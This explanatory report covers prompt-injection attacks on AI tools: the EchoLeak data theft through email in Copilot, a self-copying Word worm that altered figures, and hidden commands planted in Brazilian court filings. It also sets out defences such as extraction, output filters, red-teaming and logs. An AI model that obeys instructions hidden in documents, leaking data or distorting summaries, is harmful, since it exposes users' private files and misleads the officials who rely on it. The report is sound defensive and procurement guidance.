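### EchoLeak: data theft through an email

Security researchers found a flaw, named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to a user's email, files and chats. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. Copilot would later read the email, collect private information and send it outside the organisation, without the employee clicking or doing anything else. Bush and Gray say the files at risk were those in OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams, where many institutions keep most of their working documents. Copilot met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft.

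The flaw's official severity score is 9.3 out of 10, where 9 or more is critical. The score reflects how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage could follow, but not whether anyone has used it.

The researchers, at Aim Security, told Microsoft about the flaw before publishing it in June 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything, and said no customers had been affected. Institutions could do little to check that claim, because the attack was designed so that employees would not notice it.

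EchoLeak was a real flaw in Copilot, but the known attack was a demonstration by researchers. Bush and Gray nevertheless include it among "documented real-world incidents" and describe an email that caused Copilot to send out data. A reader could easily conclude that a criminal had stolen data from a company.

### A Word document that copies its own instructions

On 28 July 2026, Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy published a different Copilot flaw in *Context Collapse, Part 3*, a post on his blog En Klype Salt. Copilot in Word can draft or edit a document using other files as sources. Måløy showed that hidden instructions in a source file could make Copilot change the new document and copy the instructions into it. The new document could then affect the next one in the same way, like a worm, which is software that spreads by copying itself.

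Måløy gives the example of an employee who downloads a market analysis from a trusted website, unaware that an attacker has altered the file. The employee uses it to draft a financial report with Copilot, which changes some of the company's figures. A colleague later uses that report as a source for another one, which also contains errors. The errors can now spread without the original file, through documents that come from colleagues.

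The grants office could face the same problem if its officers drafted funding recommendations from applicants' files. A wrong sum and the instruction that caused it could both pass from an application into a recommendation, and then into the annual budget report.

Måløy gave Microsoft the exact prompts, videos and instructions for reproducing the attack. The two sides agreed to wait 90 days before publication, then extended the period twice, to 144 days in total.

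| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reported the flaw to Microsoft |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirmed the behaviour and began work on it |
| 3 April | Microsoft released the first mitigation, a new editing feature |
| 9 April | The original prompt failed, but Måløy succeeded with a new one that altered financial figures |
| 10 April | Microsoft opened a second case |
| 8 June | Microsoft asked Måløy to delay publication until 15 July |
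| 14 July | Microsoft released the second mitigation, an upgrade to the model GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | Måløy reproduced the attack, including the copying, with the newer GPT-5.6 |
| 28 July | Måløy published his findings |

The first mitigation failed against a revised attack, like many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. The second relied on a better model, but a single successful attack shows that the upgrade did not fix the flaw.

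The mitigations may still have helped. jmason.ie's *AI Worming through Word* (2026) quotes Måløy as saying that each fix "raised the bar", because he had to alter his prompts afterwards. A success on GPT-5.6 also does not show how often the attack works. If it had succeeded in half of attempts before the upgrade and one in 200 afterwards, users would be much safer, although the flaw would still exist.

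Microsoft's position, known mainly from Måløy's account, was that the behaviour was real. The company worked with him and fixed the particular prompts he submitted, but they disagree about whether that is enough. Måløy had reported a class of attacks in which text from a source file influences Copilot and copies itself onward. He wrote that no robust mitigation for it was available, so he described the attack in general terms and withheld the prompts.

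Constantin (2026), *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*, and iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* repeated that the flaw had survived both changes. On 17 August, jmason.ie was still criticising Microsoft for failing to address it usefully. Microsoft does not appear to have announced a complete fix since then, and there is no public report of a criminal using the flaw.

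Måløy advises customers to treat outside documents as untrusted, review them before giving them to Copilot, and check the result before sharing it. This advice is sensible but hard to follow. Customers need software that displays hidden text to review the source files, and somebody has to compare each figure in the result with its source, which takes up some of the time Copilot was meant to save. Tallam and Miller propose a permanent tag for anything derived from an uploaded file. This would address the cause more directly, if the tag survived when staff saved and shared the document.

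### Harm, and who noticed

| Case | Who or what noticed | Known effect | State of the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parauapebas | Galileu, then the judge | None on the proceedings | Lawyers fined about R$84,250 |
| Bahia | Galileu | None reported | Lawyer fined, further investigation |
| Superior Court of Justice | The court's search of its files | Not established by the count | At least 40 filings found, penalties possible |
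| Elliott | A person at the court | None, since no AI reviewed the filing | Plaintiff must file on paper |
| EchoLeak | Security researchers | No customers affected, according to Microsoft | Fixed |
| Copilot in Word | A researcher | Altered documents in tests | No complete fix announced |

The people who hid text in court filings wanted to influence real cases, or at least gave the court reason to think so, but their known attempts did not change any result. The Microsoft flaws could have done far more damage, but the people who demonstrated them were trying to get them fixed. An institution that looked only at confirmed harm, of which there was almost none, would underestimate the risk, while severity scores alone might lead it to assume that thefts had been common.

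The possible harm also differs in scale. A command in a petition could distort a draft in one case, where a judge and an opposing lawyer might still catch the error. EchoLeak could expose an employee's files, but Microsoft could fix the flaw for every customer at once. The Word flaw could spread wrong figures through many documents, and a fix to Copilot would not correct reports people had already saved.

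Nobody in these cases is known to have discovered an attack because an AI system's answer looked wrong. Galileu's filter examined the file, the Connecticut court noticed odd spacing on the page, and the researchers already knew what they had planted. An office whose main safeguard is an officer who reads the summary may therefore catch absurd results but miss a good attack, which would produce a reasonable-looking summary.

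Luck also helped reveal the hidden text in Connecticut. The text took up space, and the reader knew Elliott's other filings well enough to notice a difference. A shorter command in an ordinary margin might have gone unnoticed, and a clerk handling thousands of filings from strangers would have had less to compare the filing with.

### Why successful attacks rarely become cases

No hidden command has been confirmed to work in court, but some may have worked undetected. In Galileu, the same filter blocks and reports attacks, so every attempt it catches is a failed one. An attempt that gets past the filter produces no alert. The judge receives a draft that looks ordinary, and the lawyer who benefits has good reason to stay silent.

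The public record can greatly understate the success rate if failures are more likely than successes to become known. Suppose lawyers make 100 attempts, of which 20 succeed. If 60% of the failures but only 5% of the successes become known, the public record will contain 48 failures and one success. The recorded success rate would be about 2%, compared with a true rate of 20%.

In general, let *s* be the true success rate, *a* the chance that a success becomes known, and *b* the chance that a failure does. The share of successes among known cases is:

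*sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

This equals *s* only if successes and failures are equally likely to become known. Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for court filings, so the known cases cannot be corrected to give the true rate.

The number of known cases also depends on where people look. Brazil has several because its labour courts share a tool with a filter, its Supreme Federal Court built a detector, and the STJ searched its files. A country may have no reported cases because its litigants are honest or because its courts have never checked. After the publicity around Parauapebas, more courts knew what to look for, so a rise in reports could reflect better detection as well as more attempts.

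Researchers' demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but not that anyone has suffered from it. Måløy, for example, chose the files, wrote the prompts and could keep trying. His work is in one respect stronger evidence than a news report of an attack, because Microsoft could follow his steps and confirmed the behaviour. An institution can use such a demonstration to decide what to test, but not to estimate how many attacks to expect.

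Several reports of an event may also come from one source. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*, Constantin's article and the item on jmason.ie are all based on Måløy's post, so the number of reports reflects how much attention the flaw received rather than how many people reproduced it.

Two incident database entries on the Parauapebas case could lead someone counting harmful incidents to count a failed attempt as a success. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1497* (2026) rests on a single report, from the court that built Galileu. The entry lists defendants in Brazilian labour cases among those allegedly harmed, although the judge found no concrete harm to the proceedings. The AI-generated explanation in OECD's *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará* describes the system as "intentionally misled", which contradicts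 the courts' account that Galileu blocked the text.

Labels can also mislead in the other direction. In the largest confirmed loss that Bush and Gray describe, attackers used stolen access tokens from an AI chat product called Drift to reach customer data at more than 700 organisations in August 2025. They did not use prompt injection, because the tokens already gave them the same access as the model. A register of "AI incidents" could list this theft beside Parauapebas, although a filter for hidden text would not have prevented it.

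Searching old files is the best available way to find attacks that worked, because it does not depend on someone noticing a suspicious result. The STJ could run its tool on each of the 40 or more filings with and without the hidden passage, and a judge could check whether any difference in the output was reflected in the court's decision. The test would be most reliable if the court had kept the model version used at the time, since a newer one might ignore a command that the old one followed.

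## How institutions assess a tool before adopting it

To find out whether a hidden command influenced an old decision, a court needs to know which model processed the filing and what the output was. It will have those records only if someone arranged to keep them before the tool went into use. Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of most of the country's courts, recommended keeping such records in its *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026), four weeks after the Parauapebas judgment. The note covers any AI tool that courts build, buy or use, and its measures are not binding. The council approved it unanimously on 9 June and sent it to courts on 12 June for information and possible action.

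### Finding out what staff already use

Six months earlier, the council knew little about what it would be protecting. CNJ's *Relatório de IA no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) collected data from 51 courts. CNJ's *Ata N. 2429823* (2025), the minutes of the meeting that discussed the results, records 55 projects in Sinapses, the national register of court AI, and notes that most projects were missing from it. In the data, 53% of responses reported institutional licences, 23% the court's own systems, and 20% personal accounts, some of them free. In 28% of cases, AI use in judicial decisions was not recorded automatically.

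A court cannot test or restrict a chatbot that a clerk uses through a personal account, and a filter like Galileu's never receives the file. A grants office could have the same problem if its officers already paste applications into a chatbot, so its assessment should begin by asking them whether they do.

The CNJ wants Sinapses to hold at least 15 facts about each system. The right-hand column below shows what the grants office might enter for its own tool.

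| Subject | Fields in the inventory | The grants tool |
|---|---|---|
| Use and exposure | Purpose, type of model, generative AI, outside documents, OCR, links to case systems, retrieval from knowledge bases, confidential data | Summarises and prioritises applications with a language model, reads scans, searches past files that include bank details |
| Safeguards | Output filters, separation of suspect content, audit trails, human supervision, incident response | Officer review and basic logs |
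| History | Past adversarial tests, stage of approval or use | No attack tests, about to start a pilot |

An entry like this takes an hour to write and shows where to look first. The tool reads outsiders' files, can reach private data, and has never faced an attack. The CNJ would give such a system priority, because its first round of work is to cover language models that process outside documents. The inventory records the type of model but not the version, so an entry could look current long after the vendor had replaced the model.

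### Keeping visible and suspect text apart

The CNJ argues that security has to begin when software extracts the text, before the model reads anything. The software should keep each passage's size, colour, contrast, position, layer and page number. It can then use the text a person would normally see as the main basis for summaries and searches, and store suspect content separately. Suspect content includes tiny or white text, hidden layers, comments, unusual metadata and anything outside the visible page.

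This approach also keeps injected data, such as a hidden list of awards, away from the model, which a filter that looks for commands does not. It would not stop a false claim in the visible text.

The searchable text in a scanned letter is in an invisible layer, so software that ignored all invisible text would leave the model with no text. The software has to run OCR on the image and use that result instead. It can also compare the OCR result with the invisible layer to find any words that appear only in that layer.

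The CNJ advises against silently deleting suspect text, because it may be evidence. The software should keep the passage, record why it was set aside, and let a person examine it. Courts should also note the discovery in the case file, with the document's identifier, the kind of text, what the AI system did with it, the time, and the model version. The judge then decides how to proceed. A grants office could similarly write to the applicant before drawing any conclusion, since the text may have come from a template.

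Ideally, a separate program does all this before the generative tool receives anything. The buyer can then also change AI vendors without losing the protection.

### Why output filters are not enough

The note separates two kinds of harm. In the first, the system reveals something it should not, such as a password, a sealed document or its own internal instructions. A filter with fixed rules can catch much of this because the institution can list the forbidden content in advance. The rules run outside the model, so a command in a document cannot override them.

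Fixed rules can also stop a tool from exceeding its purpose. A tool that summarises court documents is not meant to rule on them, so the CNJ suggests blocking phrases such as "I grant the request" or sending them for review. The grants office could treat a summary that announces an award the same way.

Filters are much worse at catching the second kind of harm, manipulation of the model's judgement. A summary can look impartial even when a hidden command has shaped it. For example, if the model leaves out a gap in an association's budget, the output contains no forbidden word for a filter to detect.

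The CNJ recommends fixed formats, which it calls response contracts, to make manipulation easier to notice. A case summary would have fields for the main facts, the requests, the legal grounds, the relevant documents, the disputed points and the uncertainties, preferably with a page reference for each. A classifier would give its suggested category, its confidence, the evidence it used and the alternatives. An officer who reads "four previous awards, page 3" can check the claim on that page. References help less with omissions, because a fact missing from the summary has no reference to follow. A required field such as "conflicts of interest disclosed" is better protection, because an officer can check an answer of "none" against the form.

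### Why human review is not enough

Itabira Online reports that under a resolution Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) approved in February 2025, a judge must interpret, verify and revise any AI draft of a decision and remains fully responsible for it.

The council now considers that requirement necessary but insufficient. The ruling that approved the note, CNJ's *Nota Técnica 0004183-33.2026.2.00.0000* (2026), includes an opinion by Rodrigo Badaró, the member who presented it. He wrote that formally stating that the decision remains human does not deal with the risk. AI affects how courts sort cases and which information they select, so it can influence a judge's view before the judge decides. Judges and staff also need the technical means to identify and isolate manipulation attempts.

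The CNJ's note lists what reviewers need: sources for each statement, marked suspect passages, stated uncertainties, logs, output controls and a description of how the system should normally behave. The CNJ warns that without these, review may become a formality, especially where there are many cases. It also recommends training, because a reviewer who has never heard of prompt injection is unlikely to look for it.

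The state courts of Minas Gerais have a procedure that relies more on instructions to the model. The procedure recommends that judges use defensive prompts, keep a person in the loop, and have their courts add technical protection, according to TJAC (2026), a July note from the state court of Acre. CIJMG (2026), the Minas Gerais note itself, also calls for training and for sanctions against lawyers who plant commands. A defensive prompt, which tells the model to disregard instructions in the documents, is free and can be used by a judge today, whereas a new extraction system may take a court a year to buy. In the experiments with planted text, such warnings protected agents fairly well, but a similar instruction in résumé screening made the model reject more honest candidates. A defensive prompt is a reasonable stopgap if the institution also tests how it affects files without planted commands.

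### Testing the whole pipeline

The CNJ wants auditors to attack the document pipeline as well as the model. Its proposed tests use petitions, PDFs, images and knowledge bases that contain hidden or off-page text, malicious metadata, active links, images that mislead OCR, and material planted in the archive. Auditors would check whether the software preserved visual details, separated suspect text and recorded where each passage came from.

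A tool can pass a test of the model alone and still fail a test of the whole system, for instance because its extraction program merges a comment into the main text. The CNJ warns that very short tests can create a false sense of security. It recommends varied scenarios, adaptive attacks and repeated rounds, but sets no maximum attack success rate.

The note groups its safeguards into three maturity levels so that courts can introduce them in stages. The council feared that courts would respond with paperwork if it asked for everything at once.

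| Level | Measures |
|---|---|
| Initial | Documented purpose and data sources, a declaration that the tool reads outside documents, human supervision, logs, a policy on confidential data, basic output controls |
| Recommended | Safe extraction, separation of suspect content, labelling of documents as untrusted, structured answers, links to evidence |
| Advanced | Red-teaming, adaptive tests, extra detection of manipulated meaning, checks on knowledge bases, robustness measurements, regular adversarial audits |

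The order is practical but has two awkward results. The first level includes human supervision, but the links to evidence that make supervision effective come only at the second. A court could also complete the first two levels without anyone having tested its tool with an attack. A small office would do better to run a modest attack test earlier. A test with fifty planted files takes a few days of staff time and shows which of the other measures the office needs most.

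The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 binds US federal agencies and gives people a way to appeal. The Brazilian note is voluntary and offers no new appeal, but it is far more specific about what to plant in a test file. A city could sensibly base its test plan on the Brazilian note and its appeal procedure on the memorandum.

### Questions for the vendor and terms for the contract

For new contracts, the CNJ recommends minimum requirements that match its technical advice: safe extraction, separation of hidden content, output filters, logs, links between answers and sources, documentation of the system's design, an incident plan and a means of human review. Courts should adapt existing contracts gradually, according to risk, to avoid interrupting essential services.

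The list does not include advance notice of a new model or a right to repeat the tests, and a buyer outside Brazil's courts should add both. Each question below has a matching contract term because a salesperson's answer may not hold after the next update.

| Question before buying | Term in the contract |
|---|---|
| Which model, version and settings does the tool use? | Notice of any change, with time to retest before it takes effect |
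| What text does the model receive from a PDF or scan? | Access to the extracted text, with hidden passages marked |
| Which attacks did the vendor try in uploaded files, and how many attempts did each get? | Permission for the buyer or its contractor to attack the tool |
| Which files, databases and outbound channels can the tool reach? | Every power off until the buyer turns it on |
| Which attacks still work? | A deadline for reporting newly found weaknesses |
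| What do the logs contain, and for how long? | The right to export them, including after the contract ends |
| What happens if the tool fails a later test? | The right to return to the earlier version or stop paying |

A large vendor may refuse to negotiate with one city office, but the refusal is still useful information, particularly if a competitor agrees. Offices can also buy jointly. The CNJ's survey found little cooperation between Brazilian courts on AI, which suggests that many were solving the same problems separately.

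### Records that allow an incident to be replayed

After a suspected attack, the CNJ would have a court keep the original document, the model version, the institution's prompt, the settings, the input and output, the user's name, and any filters or alerts that were triggered. The court would also store a hash of the relevant passages, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters the text. With these records, staff can rerun the document under controlled conditions.

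A version number may not be enough to reproduce an output if the model runs on the vendor's computers, because the vendor may have withdrawn that version. A buyer can ask for access to old versions for a fixed period. Without that access, the saved output still shows what the officer read, even if nobody can reproduce it.

These logs are also a risk because they hold confidential applications and sometimes working attacks. They need the same access limits as the original files and a deletion date.

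### What Brazilian courts have done since June

Some courts addressed prompt injection before the council did. The state court of Rondônia (TJRO) had issued its own note on prompt injection in documents, *Segurança de sistemas de Inteligência Artificial no contexto judiciário* (2025), the previous November. PB Agora's *Prompt Injection* reports that the state court of Paraíba adopted new protections for its AI tools on 21 July, after the CNJ's note. On 12 August, the technology committee of the Superior Court of Justice (STJ) took note of the CNJ's recommendations. The minutes published by the STJ record no decision to adopt them, although the court was already searching its files for hidden commands.

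The national parts of the programme are harder to trace. Sinapses already had a technical team and a budget for its redesign in December 2025, but the CNJ does not appear to have published an inventory of exposed systems or the results of any adversarial audit. A CNJ resolution lets courts develop their own tools if they meet national standards for audit, monitoring and transparency, so progress depends partly on dozens of separate courts.

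*Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* (Queiroz, 2026) explains that courts must automatically log the use of generative AI in drafting decisions, while judges may choose whether to tell the parties. *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026) reports that only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose it. Courts can use the logs to investigate a suspicious decision, but a litigant who does not know that AI summarised the case has little reason to ask for an investigation.

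### What each kind of evidence establishes

A vendor will usually offer documents before it offers access to the product. They are worth reading, and each answers a different question.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What the vendor is willing to state in writing | Whether the statements are true |
| Certificate | That an assessor found certain processes or measures within a stated scope | How often attacks succeed |
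| Vendor's test report | Results for the version, settings and attacks the vendor chose | Results for other attacks and for the buyer's files |
| Independent red-teaming | Weaknesses that outside specialists found in the time they had | Weaknesses they missed, and how often real attackers will try |
| Pilot | How the tool and the staff cope with ordinary work | Resistance to attacks, which are rare in a small sample |

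Questionnaires take little effort and quickly rule out some products, such as those whose vendor cannot say which model they use. But the CNJ recommends that its national survey establish how exposed each court's systems are, as well as what the court declares about them. A buyer should be just as cautious about a vendor's declarations, and write the important ones into the contract so that a false answer has consequences.

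The parts of a vendor's test report that describe failures deserve the most attention. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra gave much more reassuring results than attacks from outside contests did. If a report omits the number of attempts or the source of the attacks, an institution can therefore learn little from it about how the tool would withstand an applicant who keeps trying.

In red-teaming, specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. A successful attack is strong evidence of a weakness because the vendor can reproduce it. If a week of attacks fails, that is weaker evidence that the tool is secure, and its value depends on the specialists' skill and on whether they could revise their attacks. The buyer should ask them to attack the finished product using PDFs and scans, because results from testing the model alone often do not apply to the product.

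A pilot tests things that no vendor can test in advance, such as whether officers understand the warnings and how the tool reads the city's own forms. Suppose the office runs 500 applications through the tool over a month while officers continue to decide without it. If 1% of applications contain hidden text, the pilot will include about five, which is too few to establish an attack success rate even if all five attacks fail, so the office has to add hostile files of its own.

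### Measuring how often officers catch errors

Judges who use AI often say they check its work. Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a civil judge in São Paulo, told Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, that his team's use was far from blind delegation and that he insisted on checking everything. His account is evidence of a careful routine, but it cannot show what proportion of errors the routine catches, because a reviewer cannot count the errors he misses. The CNJ's note does not give this proportion either.

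A grants office can measure how often its officers catch false summaries. Staff take 60 past applications and write a false summary of each, with errors like those a successful attack would cause, such as an award that never happened, a missing conflict of interest, or a budget gap described as a surplus. They mix these with several hundred correct summaries and give them to officers at the usual pace. The officers know that a test will happen that quarter but not which files are part of it. Because the applications are old, no applicant can lose money.

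Suppose the officers catch 30 of the 60 false summaries. The best estimate is that they miss half of such errors, though the true share is probably between 38% and 62%. The false summaries have to be plausible, because absurd ones would be easier to catch and the test would overstate how many errors the officers normally find.

The office can use the same test to compare two screens. Half the officers see only the summary, while the others see each statement beside the page it came from. If the second group catches many more errors, the office can require that screen from the vendor. It should also record how long each review takes. If reading an application takes ten minutes and checking a summary carefully takes four, the tool saves 1,000 hours a month. If checking takes nine minutes, the tool saves about 170 hours, and the purchase may not be worth the added risk.

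### The grants office sets its conditions

The office first writes down what the tool is for. The tool will extract fields, summarise applications and suggest a priority for each, which will affect only the order in which officers read them. Nobody may use it to reject an application automatically. The worst likely harms are an undeserved award and the exposure of applicants' bank details.

Next, the office removes every capability the tool does not need for that work. The model gets one application at a time and cannot search the archive, send messages or change payment records. Officers see its summary as plain text without working links. With these limits, it is very unlikely that anyone could steal other applicants' data through the model, and the main remaining problem is distorted results.

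The office then tests the tool on its own files. It uses the 50 applications that staff have already prepared in three formats. It also uses scans with unreadable amounts and copies of real applications with planted commands and false claims. The vendor doesn't receive these files beforehand. A tester gets several days to revise attacks that fail.

An institution must set its thresholds for approving a tool before it sees the results, because an office that has already spent money on a pilot will be tempted to accept any result.

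| Test | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text makes the tool act or reveal another file | No successes, and no permission that would make one possible | One success could expose many applicants |
| Planted text that has passed the filter raises the priority | Less than 5% | Keeps expected harm from simple attacks to about one case a year |
| Filter flags an innocent application | At most 1% | About 100 files a month, or eight hours of checking |
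| Tool enters a number for an unreadable amount | None in 60 scans | An officer cannot recognise an invented amount |

The limits are judgements based on this office's budget and staff, and another institution could justify different ones. A benefits agency might set a much lower limit for changed results, because a mistake could leave a family without income.

### Estimating what gets through

Suppose that 100 hostile files arrive each month and the filter misses 4% of them. The office has planted 60 attacks that get past the filter, and none swayed the model, so it uses the 95% upper bound of 5%. From its test of officers, it assumes that half of the distorted results escape review. The expected number of successful attacks is:

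100 × 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.1 a month

That is about one every ten months. Now suppose that the attackers adapt, so that the filter misses half of their files and half of those sway the model. Half of the distorted results still escape review:

100 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 a month

The second result is 125 times the first, although the number of hostile files is the same. The second case is deliberately severe, since most hidden text in real résumés is simple and few grant applicants could practise on the tool. But a few capable attackers can change the total. If ten of the 100 files come from a consultant who adapts and 90 from ordinary applicants, the consultant's files produce 1.25 successful attacks a month and the others 0.09.

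Even the first calculation may be too optimistic, because multiplying the shares is correct only if each one is measured on the files that got past the previous safeguard. Offices usually test safeguards separately, and one well-made attack can defeat several of them. For example, a short, plausible claim of past awards may contain nothing the filter detects, influence the model's output because it looks like evidence, and lead to a summary that no officer would question.

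Suppose the four files that pass the filter are all of this type, and that they sway the model 80% of the time and escape review 90% of the time. The office should then expect 4 × 0.8 × 0.9, or almost three, successful attacks a month. Because the other 96 attacks are crude, separate tests on all 100 files could produce average success rates of only 4% against the filter, 5% against the model and 50% against review. By multiplying those averages, the office would predict 0.1 successful attacks a month, nearly 30 times too few.

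Safeguards that share a component can also fail together. If the filter and the summariser use the same model, text that misleads one may mislead the other, and a single update can weaken both. Officers may also read less carefully when the filter has given no warning. The CNJ has good reason to combine several safeguards, but a buyer cannot assume that each one reduces the risk as much as it would alone.

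It is better to send the same attacks through the whole chain, from upload to the officer's decision, and count how many succeed. But confirming a success rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a successful attack, each reviewed by an officer. A small office can run perhaps 60, and even if no attack succeeded, that would show only that the rate is probably below 5%. The office should therefore give the decision-maker both estimates, 0.1 and 12.5, and explain which assumptions account for the difference.

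### One person accepts the risk

In the grants office, the director responsible for the awards should decide whether the tool is good enough. The vendor has an interest in the sale, and the technology team does not control the grants budget. The director also needs the power to reject the tool, because otherwise the approval is only a formality.

The director's statement can fit on a page. It names the tool, the model version and the permitted use, and lists the test results, including any threshold the tool missed. It gives the estimated risk and the reason for accepting it. It should also expire, perhaps after a year, so that continued use requires a new decision.

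Brazil's resolution makes the individual judge responsible for each decision. A judge can correct a bad summary but usually cannot choose the court's software or inspect its filter. If no one else is named as responsible, the judge takes the blame for choices other people made.

### Monitoring and retesting

After adoption, staff reread a random sample of applications each month without the summary. This works well for ordinary errors but poorly for attacks. If 100 of 10,000 applications were hostile, a random sample of 100 would contain only about one of them, so the office also plants a few test files every month and checks whether the filter, the model and the officers respond as before. Test files need a hidden case number so that staff can remove them before any payment.

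The office should decide in advance what would make it stop using the tool. It would suspend the tool at once after a confirmed leak. A rise in flagged files might mean more attacks or a change in the filter, so staff would examine the files before drawing a conclusion. Applicants need a simple way to ask for a human reading, and their complaints also provide evidence of errors that officers missed.

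The office should retest the tool after any change to the model, and after changes that the vendor may not describe as a new model, such as a lower reasoning setting. It should also retest after a change to the prompt, the extraction software, the filter or the tool's access to data.

The office can first run the old test files on the new version to compare it with the earlier one, then add new attacks, since the vendor may have trained its latest model on the old types. Until the new version meets the thresholds, the office keeps the earlier one or returns to reading by hand. If the vendor gives no notice of changes, the office can run a set of 20 files every week. That is too few to detect a slight decline, but enough to reveal a jump from one successful attack to eight.

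### Adopting with limits, or keeping AI out

Volume is the main argument for adoption. Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário* (2026) reports that Edson Fachin, who heads both the CNJ and the Supreme Federal Court, defended the use of AI by citing 75 million cases. He said it would help identify procedural abuse without replacing judges. Corcioli told Galf that he moved to a civil court only because he was willing to use AI on its enormous, repetitive workload. Delay also harms people. A club that waits six months for a roof repair, for example, may lose its building.

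A ban may fail to keep AI out. Staff under pressure can turn to personal accounts, as some in Brazil's courts already do, and the institution then has no filter, logs or contract covering that use. An approved tool with few powers could be safer than an unenforced ban, and it can also reveal hidden text that an officer reading the page would not see.

Barboza and Buss (2026) argue in *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?* that the CNJ's resolution regulates the risks of AI but leaves decisive stages of judging uncontrolled. A judge who writes every word of a judgment may have relied on software to choose which precedents and passages to read. Requiring a human signature at the end does not make up for a document the judge never saw. The same objection applies to more limited tools, even one that only sets the reading order, if the money runs out before officers reach the last documents.

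The CNJ's resolution bans systems that rank people by their behaviour or predict crime, according to Itabira Online. Other uses may be lawful but not worth the risk. If the grants office awards 12 large grants a year, reading those applications by hand takes a few days, and a single manipulated summary could misdirect more money than the tool saves. Checking conflicts of interest may also not be worth the risk, because the dangerous error is an omission, which an officer can find only by reading the file.

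For the thousands of small applications, the office could instead use AI to extract fields and find missing documents, which officers can quickly check against the page, and set priority by published rules. This might save less time than having the AI suggest a priority, but the AI would no longer produce a rating that a hidden command could raise.
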